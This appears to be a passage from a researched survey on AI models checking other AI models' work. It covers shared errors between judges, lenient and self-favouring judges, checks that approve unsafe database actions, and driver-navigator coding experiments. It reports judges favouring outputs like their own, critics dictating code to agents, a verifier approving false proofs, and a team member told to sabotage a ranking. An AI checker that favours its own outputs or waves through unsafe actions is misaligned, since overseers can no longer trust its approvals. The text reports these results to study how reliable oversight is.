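Choosing a checker from a different model family doesn't always reduce shared errors. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan usually found more dependence between judges from the same provider than between judges from different ones. On a summarization task, however, two DeepSeek models were slightly less dependent than the average cross-provider pair. In the fact-checking experiments of *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Knowing which company made each model is therefore only a rough substitute for measuring how much their errors overlap.

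*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports more hopeful results for recent models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an agent's work met a list of requirements. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. GPT-5.4, for example, often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as compulsory.

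This need not contradict the finding that strong models err alike, because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Low overlap also doesn't show that errors are independent. If overlap means the share of items both models got wrong among those at least one got wrong, two judges with independent errors and 20% error rates would overlap by only about 11%. The three models could easily have shared more errors than chance would produce and still complemented each other well.

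*Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a case where a second company's model helped AI agents searching for a proof of an open mathematical problem. A Gemini verifier approved three false solutions in twelve attempts, calling one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". A GPT verifier rejected all three. But no verifier other than Gemini approved anything, and a verifier that rejected every proof unread would have blocked the same three. The GPT model may therefore have helped by being strict as much as by knowing something different.

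### Leniency and self-preference

A checker can also miss errors because it approves too much, even if it doesn't share the producer's blind spots. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations* describes a study at the National University of Singapore in which 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. The same 14 models then judged the feedback. They recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid.

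Overall accuracy can hide this. If 90 of 100 pieces of feedback are valid, a judge that recognizes 96% of the valid ones and 25% of the invalid ones is right about 89% of the time, slightly less often than a judge that approves everything, which is right 90% of the time.

Leniency alone needn't create covariance. Suppose a checker approves 75% of wrong drafts at random, whatever the task. Then μ(x) is always 0.75 and the covariance is zero, but if the producer errs on 20% of tasks, errors will still escape on 15% of tasks. Replacing the checker with an equally lenient model from another company wouldn't change that rate. Making the checker stricter would lower it but cause more false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 14 at recognizing invalid feedback, at 53.5%, but it recognized only 83.8% of the valid feedback. In the example with 90 valid pieces, only about a quarter of its objections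 would be correct.

The Singapore researchers counted feedback as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges objected to it. The largest error in their estimates of a model's quality was 2.8%, compared with 14.8% for a majority vote. That works well for ranking models. It is weaker evidence about checking individual pieces of work, because an average can be accurate even if the rule rejects some valid feedback and accepts a similar amount of invalid feedback. The result may also not apply to checking programs, because the judges assessed comments about programs, and a model might be more or less lenient with the programs themselves.

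Self-preference is a different problem, in which a model judges its own output more favourably than it deserves. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies that found this bias, and ask whether using a different model as the judge is enough to avoid it. They had nine judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without access to the correct answers. Judges tended to give higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble good judges, which explains part of the correlation. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained.

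In one example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the same benchmark, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge ranked the two models in the wrong order, and it may well have been lenient too, since it gave both much higher marks than their multiple-choice scores.

Shared errors can produce the same pattern as favouritism. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key and marked the other models against it. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the judge model. The judge never read their answers, so it couldn't have recognized or preferred them. Their scores were too high because they had made the same mistakes as the judge.

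A model shows favouritism when it approves an error in its own work that it would reject in the same text from someone else. Gemma came close to this in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, where it showed extra confidence in its own answers when they were visible. A fresh session may remove that effect, but it won't supply a rule that the checker doesn't know.

### Missing knowledge

Zietsman (2026) ran three small tests of what happens when a reviewer lacks the relevant rule. Each test used five short Python functions, each with one planted error, and every reviewer examined every function five times. The first test used textbook errors, such as a mistake in the leap-year rule, and Claude caught every one in every run.

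Zietsman next tested Claude on functions that were wrong only by the conventions of some profession. Zietsman repeated this test with neutral descriptions because the original descriptions inside the functions stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. Claude still caught three of the errors every time. In all five runs, it missed an incorrect method of estimating interest rates between two known dates, raising a concern about sorting instead and declaring the calculation correct.

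The last test added reviewers from other companies. Codex was running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Amazon Q was running a version of Claude, so the four reviewers came from three model families. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer caught the error:

| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
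| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Forbidden code accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong calculation of an electricity bill | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The diagnosis error concerned a rule in ICD-10-CM, the US system of medical codes. A hospital can't record a code for the external cause of an injury, such as a fall, as the patient's main diagnosis. None of the reviewers mentioned the rule in any of the 20 runs, so running them again or letting them vote would not have helped. Using a different model did help with the fuel reserves. Gemini flagged the swapped figures in every run, whereas Claude stated each time that they were the official ones.

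These tests are far too small to give general rates, and Zietsman chose the last set of errors for their obscurity. The tests also measure only the reviewers, since a person planted the errors. But if neither model knows a rule, the producer is unlikely to follow it and the checker is unlikely to notice, so rare knowledge is a likely source of positive covariance. The catches could also be fragile. Amazon Q caught the gas error in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused line of code that happened to hint at the problem.

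Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can run against the code. They caught every error in all three tests, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman knew where the errors were and wrote an example for each one. A real team would have to think of the diagnosis rule before writing it down. Once the rule was written, the check would no longer depend on whether any model had learned it.

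### The case for external evidence

The shop's programmer faces the same difficulty whenever the request is unclear. Suppose the shop wants the average to leave out partly refunded orders as well as fully refunded ones. A producer that leaves out only fully refunded orders may write tests based on the same assumption, and the tests will pass. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes this as a shared failure of the program and its tests, because both come from one misreading of the specification. Asking another model to write the tests may not help if that model first reads the code and copies the misreading from it. A written example from the shop would show how to treat a partly refunded order.

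A checker can get new information even if it uses the same model as the producer. *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a same-model checker can look up a source that the producer never consulted, repeat a calculation, or focus on a single claim. The producer had the same tools but no indication of which claim would turn out to be doubtful. A blind spot can still survive if neither run examines the wrong claim.

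Whether it is better to change the model or the information is something an experiment can measure. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI*, simulated agents that proposed actions such as altering a database. An action could be unsafe because the agent had read old data, for example if someone had since withdrawn approval for the change. Two checks had to approve each action before it could go ahead. One always used the same small model, reading from the same data source as the agent. The researchers varied the model and the source for the other. The table shows the share of 849 unsafe actions that both checks approved:

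| Other check uses | Same data source | Independent data source |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| Different model | 62.9% | 22.9% |

Changing the source reduced unsafe approvals by about 41 percentage points, and changing the model reduced them by about 11. Much of that 11-point reduction may have come from the different model, Phi-4-mini, being stricter, rather than from combining different viewpoints. Working alone from the shared data, Phi-4-mini approved 63.6% of the unsafe actions, and requiring the original model's approval as well barely lowered that figure. It also rejected 31% of the safe actions, compared with 12% for the original model.

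This experiment was about outdated data, where an independent source should help most. The advantage shrank when the independent source was out of date too, and even a different model with a different source then approved 41% of the unsafe actions. The models were also small enough to run on a laptop, and a stronger one might have relied less on old data.

The checker must also be able to interpret the evidence. Zheng and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions about financial tables, and the benefit disappeared. Phi-4-mini rejected every answer. The other model approved 20% of the wrong answers when given the correct table and 17% when given the agent's corrupted table.

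In a further test on a real database, another program sometimes changed the data after the checks but before the action. Earlier checks could not prevent those errors. The researchers then had the database test every safety condition as it carried out the action, and there were no unsafe actions in 216 trials. Adding model reviewers would not have visibly improved that result, but few requirements are simple enough to write as a database rule.

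## Experiments that give two models the driver and navigator roles

Several research groups have told one model to drive and another to navigate, and counted how many programming tasks the pair solved. The pairs nearly always solved more tasks than a single model did in one attempt. It is harder to tell whether the navigator's judgement caused the improvement, because the pair usually also got more attempts, test results that the single model was not given, or help from a stronger model.

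### A navigator that plans

Two unrelated systems share the name PairCoder, and their navigators do different jobs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *A Pair Programming Framework for Code Generation*, built the earlier one, which works like this:

1. The navigator studies the problem, its unusual cases and the example tests that come with it.
2. It drafts 15 plans in plain language. The system sorts them into three groups of similar plans and keeps one from each.
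3. The navigator picks the plan most likely to give correct results, even if it is slow.
4. The driver writes a program from the plan and runs it on the example tests.
5. If the program fails, the navigator reads the error and suggests a repair, and the driver tries it.
6. If the same program or the same error comes up again, the navigator drops the plan and picks another.

The loop ends when the program passes the example tests or after ten rounds. A fixed rule, rather than the navigator's judgement, determines when to abandon a plan.

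One competition problem shows why changing plans can help. The task is to insert as few numbers as possible into a sequence so that no number is larger than its position. For the sequence 1, 3, 4, inserting a 2 is enough. The correct plan finds the largest amount by which any number exceeds its position, which is one. A wrong plan adds up these amounts and gets two. When GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, started from the wrong plan, it kept repairing the code instead of reconsidering the plan.

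The table shows the share of problems GPT-3.5 solved under different arrangements. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python exercises, and CodeContest contains competition problems.

| Arrangement | HumanEval | MBPP | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.7% | 66.8% | 6.1% |
| Up to ten attempts, stopping when the example tests pass | 75.6% | 72.8% | 9.1% |
| PairCoder with new plans but no repairs | 74.4% | 72.2% | 9.7% |
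| PairCoder with repairs but no new plans | 81.1% | 76.2% | 10.9% |
| Full PairCoder | 87.8% | 80.6% | 15.2% |

Repeated attempts alone produced between 33% and 43% of PairCoder's gain, depending on the benchmark. Both methods had the same maximum number of attempts but not the same computing budget. On HumanEval, PairCoder used about 6,000 tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per problem, five times as many as repeated attempts. On CodeContest, it used about two and a half times as many.

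Allowing more attempts probably wouldn't have helped much on HumanEval, because the search stops once a program passes the example tests, even if the program is wrong. On CodeContest, most programs never passed the example tests, so more attempts might have closed some of the gap.

Planning without repairs did about as well as trying again, though it was limited to three plans. Plans seem to help mainly when the driver can test and fix its code. Both roles used the same model, so the gain came from organizing the work and running the tests, not from combining different models.

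### A navigator that reviews

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PairCoder*, give the navigator the opposite job:

1. The driver writes a program.
2. The navigator reads the task, the program and their earlier exchanges, and either accepts the program or lists changes.
3. If the navigator accepts, the work is finished. Otherwise, the driver revises.
4. After two rejections in a row, the models swap roles, and the former navigator writes the next version.
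5. If the models reach the limit on rounds without an acceptance, the system returns the candidate it rates best.

In the system's formal description, the navigator gets no test results, so it has to judge the program by reading it. The two PairCoders match the foreman and reviewer accounts of the navigator's role, but Bryant and colleagues found that neither account fitted the professionals they recorded.

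Chen and colleagues tested 13 models, all now several generations old, on HumanEval's 164 problems, and each model did better when paired with itself than alone. GPT-4's score rose from 86.6% to 91.0%, or about seven more problems, at roughly four times the cost of a single attempt.

The researchers also tried every combination of two models. The table shows a selection of the pairs that included GPT-4:

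| Partner | Partner alone | GPT-4 drives first | GPT-4 navigates first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.6% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| WizardCoder 34B | 72.0% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.5% | 88.2% | 90.0% |
| CodeGen2.5 7B | 33.4% | 87.8% | 88.0% |
| Baichuan2 13B | 16.5% | 83.5% | 76.6% |
| MiniMax abab | 9.8% | 85.7% | 73.9% |

GPT-4 did best when paired with itself, and it did worse with the two weakest navigators than it did alone. A navigator that approved everything would have left GPT-4's first drafts unchanged and its score at about 86.6%, so these two navigators must have caused more regressions than fixes. They could cause regressions by rejecting correct programs, and they took over the writing after two rejections.

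### Review or replacement

In the right-hand column, MiniMax's result rose from 9.8% to 73.9% with GPT-4 as its navigator. Many of the extra solutions may be GPT-4's own rather than products of its review, because after rejecting two drafts GPT-4 wrote the next one itself. GPT-4 alone solved 86.6%. For anyone who has GPT-4, adding MiniMax as the driver costs more and solves fewer problems.

One of Chen and colleagues' own tests supports this. When they allowed ten rejections instead of two before a swap, accuracy fell close to that of a single model. They attribute this to an unproductive driver staying in place for too long. If so, reviews alone weren't enough to make that driver productive. Researchers could measure how much of the improvement came from review by logging which model wrote each accepted program, or by running a test in which the models never swap.

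A stronger model taking over can't explain every result. GPT-3.5 with Qwen-turbo as its navigator solved 85.0% of the problems, while alone they solved 69.5% and 57.5%. If their failures were independent, at least one of them would solve about 87% with a single attempt each. Failures usually overlap, so the pair probably also benefited from extra attempts or useful reviews. Which model drove first also mattered, sometimes a lot. Qwen 7B solved 57.7% when it drove first with CodeGen2.5 navigating, but the same models solved 35.3% with their starting roles reversed. The same-model scores are averages over nine runs after the researchers removed outliers, but the article doesn't mention repeated runs for the mixed pairs, so a single surprising score may be unreliable.

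The article compares PairCoder with larger teams of models, which used more tokens, but not with one model given the same budget for repeated attempts. Zhang and colleagues ran a comparison of that kind, and GPT-3.5 gained eight points on HumanEval just by retrying until the examples passed. Some of the 12 points that GPT-3.5 gained in the later PairCoder may therefore have been available without a navigator, but the versions of GPT-3.5 may differ, so the eight points can't be subtracted from the 12.

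The later PairCoder's sample transcripts show how little a review can contribute. In one, a rabbit has eaten 2 carrots and wants 11 more, but only 5 remain, so the function should return a total of 7. GPT-3.5, as driver, wrote a function that returns 18. The navigator, also GPT-3.5, objected to an extra bracket that wasn't there. The driver resubmitted the same code, and the navigator accepted it. The appendix presents this as a success, along with a function that fails to recognize 8 as a power of 2. The only transcript it presents as a failure ends with a program that gives the right answer on all three of the task's examples.

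These mistakes may not have affected the benchmark scores if the researchers used HumanEval's own tests in the usual way. But both faulty functions fail examples printed in their instructions, so running those examples would have exposed the errors without a second model.

### Letting the navigator see results

The successor, *PairCoder++* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), applies the driver and navigator roles to programs that produce charts, scientific figures, 3D scenes and hardware designs. The navigator receives error messages, the results of running the program, and a picture of the current output beside the target. The models still swap roles when errors persist.

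Across 17 benchmarks and seven models, the pair improved nearly every kind of output that software could check. In Blender, a 3D graphics program, the share of scripts that ran without failing rose from 20% to 78%. In TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams, the share that compiled rose by 10 to 30 percentage points with every model. Overall, the pair cost about seven times as much as a single model. Where the tools gave little information about whether the output was right, the pair did no better than a single model, and sometimes slightly worse.

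That fits the commit-gate experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which a new source of data helped more than a new model. A single driver given the same error messages and pictures might also repair many of its own programs, so comparing it with the pair would show what the navigator adds.

*From Helpful to Trustworthy* (Ayon, 2026), a doctoral research plan, proposes relying even less on the navigator's opinion. A developer who trusts one model's work because another model approved it may only have replaced one hard-to-check judgment with another. The navigator therefore has to write a formal specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A conventional program called a verifier then either proves that the code meets the specification or produces a counterexample. The developer confirms that the specification matches what they meant.

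For the shop's function, the specification might require the result to be zero if there are no orders to count, and otherwise to equal the total of the counted orders divided by their number. If the navigator wrongly includes partly refunded orders in the specification, the verifier can still prove that the code matches it. The developer is more likely to spot the mistake in a short specification than in a long program, provided they can read the notation.

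Ayon has no results yet for a driver and navigator working this way. Two earlier tools from the same research wrote specifications that passed a verifier, one for 67 of 72 programs and the other for 109 of 120. But both tools started from existing programs, and a specification that fits existing code may reproduce its bugs. Writing a specification from what a customer wants is harder.

### Interrupting the driver

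The PairCoder navigators respond only once a draft is finished, even when there are several drafts. A critic works more like a live navigator when it interrupts an agent that is searching files, editing code and running commands.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a critic comment every 5 or 10 steps while an agent tried to fix bugs from real Python projects. The agent could take up to 150 steps. Qwen3-32B fixed 8.8% of the bugs working alone and 40.6% with Anthropic's much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic.

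Much of that increase came from what the researchers call backseat driving. In 23 of 50 tasks, the agent copied more than 30% of the lines in its final change from the critic, much like the newer programmer whose senior colleague dictated code. When the researchers told Opus to give only general advice, without code or commands, this happened in only one task of 50. The agent then fixed 26.8% of the bugs, so general advice tripled its score even when it had to write the code itself.

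In one case, the critic gave useful advice after a missing software component stopped an agent from running its code. It identified the cause and told the agent to read the source code instead. This is close to Beck's description of the partner who asks whether the whole approach will work.

Advice from Opus raised the cost per task from $0.05 to $0.28, and at that price it might be better to let Opus fix the bug alone. The researchers therefore trained critics with only 4 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to give similar high-level advice. These critics raised the scores of all six agents tested by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points, although every agent was larger than its critic. Training was essential in some cases. An untrained 4-billion-parameter critic lowered the score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B from 20.4% to 16.8%, while a trained critic of the same size raised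 it to 34.8%.

An 8-billion-parameter critic raised another Qwen agent's score from 20.0% to 25.2% and cut the total cost per task from $0.08 to $0.03, because the agent took fewer steps. This is strong evidence that the gain didn't depend on extra computing. However, the scores slightly favour the critics, because Gandhi and colleagues reported the better of the two commenting intervals for each combination.

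Some of the help also had little to do with finding errors. GLM-4.7-Flash submitted a solution in 36% of its runs when working alone, but in 83% with a critic. After step 100, the system reminded the agent how many steps remained and told it to submit soon, which a timer could also do. Such reminders can't explain the improvement in GPT-OSS-120B, which already submitted 95% of the time.

### Choosing when to speak

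In *Opera*, Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026) made the interruptions more selective. Their critic reviews the work every few turns, and immediately if the agent repeats itself, keeps hitting errors, makes no visible progress or claims to have finished. It may write nothing. If it finds a problem, it writes a single note with its evidence, a correction and a test for whether the problem has been solved. A separate call to the critic's model then accepts or rejects the note before the agent can see it.

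After sending a note, the system tracks separately whether the agent tried the correction and whether the problem is gone. An agent can add exactly the line specified in the critic's note and still fail the test. The note stays open until there is evidence that the correction worked.

The next table gives the share of tasks that a Qwen3.8-27B agent completed on three benchmarks. The critic in every row but the first was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

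| Arrangement | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9% | 75.3% | 32.4% |
| Advice during the work, using a list of common errors | 68.9% | 77.7% | 36.6% |
| Checklist applied when the agent stops editing or tries to finish | 71.9% | 78.3% | 39.5% |
| Opera without the checks on its notes | 68.5% | 78.3% | 36.9% |
| Full Opera | 73.8% | 79.3% | 41.3% |

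The checklist does most of its reviewing late. It came within two percentage points of Opera on every benchmark and did better than the simpler critic that gave advice throughout. Scores varied between runs by more than two points, so this experiment offers little evidence that interrupting early is better than checking when the agent would otherwise stop. Müller's students likewise wrote almost equally correct programs whether a partner was there throughout or reviewed the code later.

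Filtering the critic's advice mattered more. Without the checks, Opera lost about two-thirds of its gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. The researchers removed two checks together, one on the advice and one on whether to close a note, so the result doesn't show which was more useful. But the same model wrote and checked the notes, so a second look by the same model can apparently still help.

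Stronger agents turned more failures into successes after feedback, but they also failed more often on tasks they had always solved without it. An unnecessary interruption therefore does more harm when the driver is strong. Mei and colleagues suggest that stronger agents act more readily on advice, good or bad.

An agent's own model could also serve as its critic. On DeepSWE, this raised the Qwen agent's score by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 8.9 for the GPT critic. The self-critic knew nothing that the agent didn't, so the researchers think the reviews helped the agent use knowledge it already had. They didn't give the agent working alone the same amount of extra computing, so repeated attempts might explain part of the gain. A smaller Qwen model solved nothing on DeepSWE with any critic. On the two benchmarks where it could solve anything, it gained at most 2.7 points from criticizing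 itself and at least 12.4 from the GPT critic.

Training a driver on records of its paired sessions can also improve its later work alone. Mei and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen model this way, and its score without a critic on unfamiliar SWE-Bench Pro projects rose from 28.7% to 38.9%. Training on a stronger model's solutions helped about as much there, but cut the small model's Terminal-Bench score from 23.6% to 7.9%. After training on its own corrected attempts, the model scored 25.8% on Terminal-Bench.

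### What the role names add

*Self-collaboration Code Generation via ChatGPT* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested a driver and an observer before either PairCoder article, although both articles describe their system as a first. It used GPT-3.5 for every role and gave it only the written descriptions from HumanEval. A coder alone solved 45.1% of the problems, and a driver and observer solved 57.4%. A coder and tester solved 56.8%, even though the tester only read the code and simulated running it. An analyst, coder and tester together solved 63.5%.

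The researchers also tested whether telling a model that it is playing a role helps. They gave the three-part team the same jobs with and without the role descriptions. The team solved 64.4% of the problems with them and 60.0% with neutral instructions, a difference of about seven problems. This is modest evidence for role prompts, from one old model. It concerns analysts and testers, so it doesn't show that the words "driver" and "navigator" improve anything.

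More rounds of revision don't help by themselves, either. In a version of the test that included example cases, GPT-3.5 solved 57.3% of the problems in one attempt. When Dong and colleagues repeatedly told it to improve its code without pointing out any faults, the score fell to 55.5%. The model sometimes changed code that had handled unusual cases correctly.

### Teams without a driver

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) assigned no roles in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. Four models answered separately, discussed the problem for four rounds and then voted. On five benchmarks, these teams fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1%.

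"Best member" here can mean a different model on each problem. On Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark with the largest gap, at least one of the four models was right on 47.5% of the questions, while the team was right on 28%, which is 41% less. But the best single model scored only 29%, one percentage point more than the team. On three other benchmarks, the team was also within two points of the best single model. It did clearly worse only on mathematics problems, with 63% against 73.5%. On most of these tests, the teams resembled the human pairs of Balijepally and colleagues, who did about as well as their better member.

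The teams also had trouble deferring to a teammate they knew was the expert. In a survival exercise, they ranked 15 items by usefulness after a crash on the Moon. One model received an expert's reasoning about every item, and the researchers told the others which model had it. The teams' rankings still had 82% more error than that model's own ranking. In one discussion, the expert model said a heating unit should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. A teammate acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the unit up to eighth place as a compromise.

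Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. But compromising kept a member who was told to sabotage the ranking from doing much damage.

These teams decided by vote, so three models could overrule the one that knew the answer. A driver and navigator can avoid this if one of them has the final say, but the designer has to choose which. In Chen and colleagues' first PairCoder, the navigator decides when the work is finished, and GPT-4 scored lower with a weak navigator than it did alone. In Opera, the agent can ignore a note, but strong agents seem to seldom ignore even bad advice. Pappu and colleagues recommend assigning roles explicitly, though their experiments didn't test whether this would close the gap.

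## Experiments on one model reviewing another's finished work

In the simplest two-model system, the producer finishes a draft and the checker reviews it once, with no conversation between them. In experiments from 2026, this review raised the share of working programs by as much as 18 percentage points or lowered it by almost nine, depending on which model wrote the draft and which reviewed it.

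### An early critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to criticize code from ChatGPT. The researchers asked paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in the code and confirm that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than programmers paid to review the same kind of code. Those reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. For errors ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred critiques written by models to those written by people 63% of the time.

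The models also reported more nonexistent bugs. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

CriticGPT was given only short pieces of code, without access to the rest of the project. Trębacz, one of the CriticGPT researchers, also worked on the later OpenAI reviewer, which was designed to raise fewer false alarms even if it caught fewer errors. By 2026, experimenters were letting checkers run code inside a whole project, or asking them to correct a draft as well as criticize it.

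### Claude and GPT-5.5 review each other

Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, asked whether developers who use both Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 should have one review the other's code. They used 116 medium and hard problems from programming contests, all published after the two models' training data ended. The checker saw the problem and the other model's draft but couldn't run any code. It had to submit a complete program, either the original if it was correct or an improved version. The researchers then ran the program against hidden tests.

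| Producer | Checker | Fixes | Regressions | Programs that passed | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 83 | $0.19 | 39 s |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | 98 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 | 5 | 104 | $0.44 | 112 s |
| Claude | None | – | – | 106 | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 | 106 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | 96 | $0.38 | 118 s |

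Both kinds of review helped GPT-5.5, and both gains were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.5 made Claude's drafts worse, but this effect was only just significant (p = 0.046). The difference between the two cross-model pairings (104 against 96) was not significant.

Claude alone solved two more problems than GPT-5.5 did with Claude reviewing its work, at about half the cost, so anyone with access to both models would have done best to use Claude alone. For someone who had to start from GPT-5.5's drafts, each extra working program cost about $1.40 with Claude as the checker and $0.95 with GPT-5.5 checking itself.

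Some of the fixes may not have corrected programming errors. In one of the cases Xiang and colleagues describe, Claude only removed formatting marks that kept the test system from reading GPT-5.5's program. They don't report how many of GPT-5.5's 33 failures were of this kind. A few lines of ordinary code could correct such failures without a second model.

### The break-even point

A checker that may change the draft can do harm as well as good, and how much of each depends on how good the drafts are. Let p be the share of drafts that are right before review. Let f be the share of wrong drafts that review fixes, and r the share of right drafts that it breaks. Then:

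change in pass rate = (1 − p) × f − p × r

Review helps only if (1 − p) × f is greater than p × r. The next table applies this rule to the four pairings. The last column gives the regression rate at which fixes and regressions would cancel out.

| Producer and checker | Fix rate | Regression rate | Break-even regression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, checked by Claude | 79% | 6.0% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5, checked by GPT-5.5 | 64% | 7.2% | 25% |
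| Claude, checked by Claude | 30% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Claude, checked by GPT-5.5 | 30% | 12.3% | 2.8% |

Only ten of Claude's drafts were wrong, and GPT-5.5 broke 13 correct ones, so it would have made the results worse even if it had fixed all ten. Of GPT-5.5's own drafts, 72% were right. At the same rates, fixing 30% of wrong drafts and breaking 12.3% of right ones, a checker would have fixed about as many of these drafts as it broke.

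The rule gets stricter as producers improve. If 99% of drafts are right and the checker fixes half of the wrong ones, it does more harm than good if it breaks more than about one right draft in 200. A designer can lower the regression rate by keeping the original draft unless the checker supplies an input on which the draft fails. Xiang and colleagues suggest the milder change of making the checker decide, before it writes any code, whether to intervene.

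### Who writes the last version

The final scores depended almost entirely on the checker. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, 98 of its own drafts and 96 of Claude's passed. With Claude as the checker, the figures were 106 and 104. This is partly because the instructions required the checker to submit a whole program. It was in effect writing its own program after seeing a draft, so its programming ability limited the result.

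A navigator doesn't rewrite the program, and neither did Müller's human reviewers, who left every change to the author. So this experiment is better evidence about letting a second model rewrite a program than about either kind of human review. An experiment could test review by having the checker return comments and the producer make the revisions.

In one regression, GPT-5.5 replaced Claude's method for finding medians, which worked, with one that failed. After reading a selection of cases, Xiang and colleagues suggest that helpful reviews repair a small part of a program and harmful ones rewrite it. They didn't count rewrites, and not all their examples fit this pattern. One fix replaced the whole method, and one regression came from deleting a single safeguard.

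Claude may have gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts because it had already checked them. It spent more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 on a first draft. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found some support for this in other models. They searched models' answers for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", which suggest a model is checking its work as it goes. These phrases appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained very little from a separate review of their own answers, while the older models gained more.

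A word like "wait" doesn't prove that a useful check followed. But if this explanation is right, GPT-5.5 might have gained as much from thinking longer about its first draft as from a separate review. Xiang and colleagues ran both models at the "high" setting and didn't try the more thorough ones.

### Two reviews by one model or one each by two

When a checker rewrites the work, it is hard to tell which errors it found, so Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had checkers only list errors. According to the run logs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each, for a total of 150. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models reviewed the material under ten sets of conditions, with three runs per piece under each set, for a total of 900 sessions.

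One review by Claude in a fresh session caught 56 of the errors, and one by GPT-5.4 caught 64. Together they caught 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh reviews by Claude caught 64 between them, or 42.7%. The 14-point difference was statistically significant, and every mixed pair of runs that Song tried scored higher than any pair of Claude reviews.

The two models' catches still overlapped more than chance would produce. Claude caught 37.3% of the errors and GPT-5.4 caught 42.7%, so if their catches were independent, the expected total would be:

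0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) ≈ 0.64

If the two models caught errors independently, they would be expected to catch about 96 between them, with about 24 caught by both. They actually caught 85, and both found the same 35. This overlap agrees with Kim and colleagues' measurements of models making the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. Adding a third checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the share of errors caught only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

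A single review by GPT-5.4 caught as many errors as two by Claude, so the mixed pair may have done better mainly because GPT-5.4 was the better checker. Song therefore compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4. Of the 145 errors for which all the sessions worked, the mixed pair caught 82 and the two GPT-5.4 reviews caught 76. That difference is too small to show that using two different models helped.

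The advantage also varied with the material. Song scored single reviews with F1, which combines the catch rate with the share of reports that are correct and is low if either is low. On code, Claude's fresh-session reviews scored 40.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% or 29.8%, depending on whether it saw the original request. On tutorials, Claude scored 24.5% and GPT-5.4 scored more than 40%. Song didn't test these differences for significance. If they are real, the best checker for a program may not be the best one for its documentation.

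A different model can also raise false alarms of its own. About 7% of the outside models' false alarms were claims that a feature or tool Claude had mentioned didn't exist. The checker may not have learned about it in training.

### Fresh sessions and second looks

In Song's data, reviews in fresh sessions had an F1 score of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the conversation that had produced the work, and the difference was not significant. Anthropic's advice and the results of Kumaran and colleagues would suggest that reviews in fresh sessions catch clearly more.

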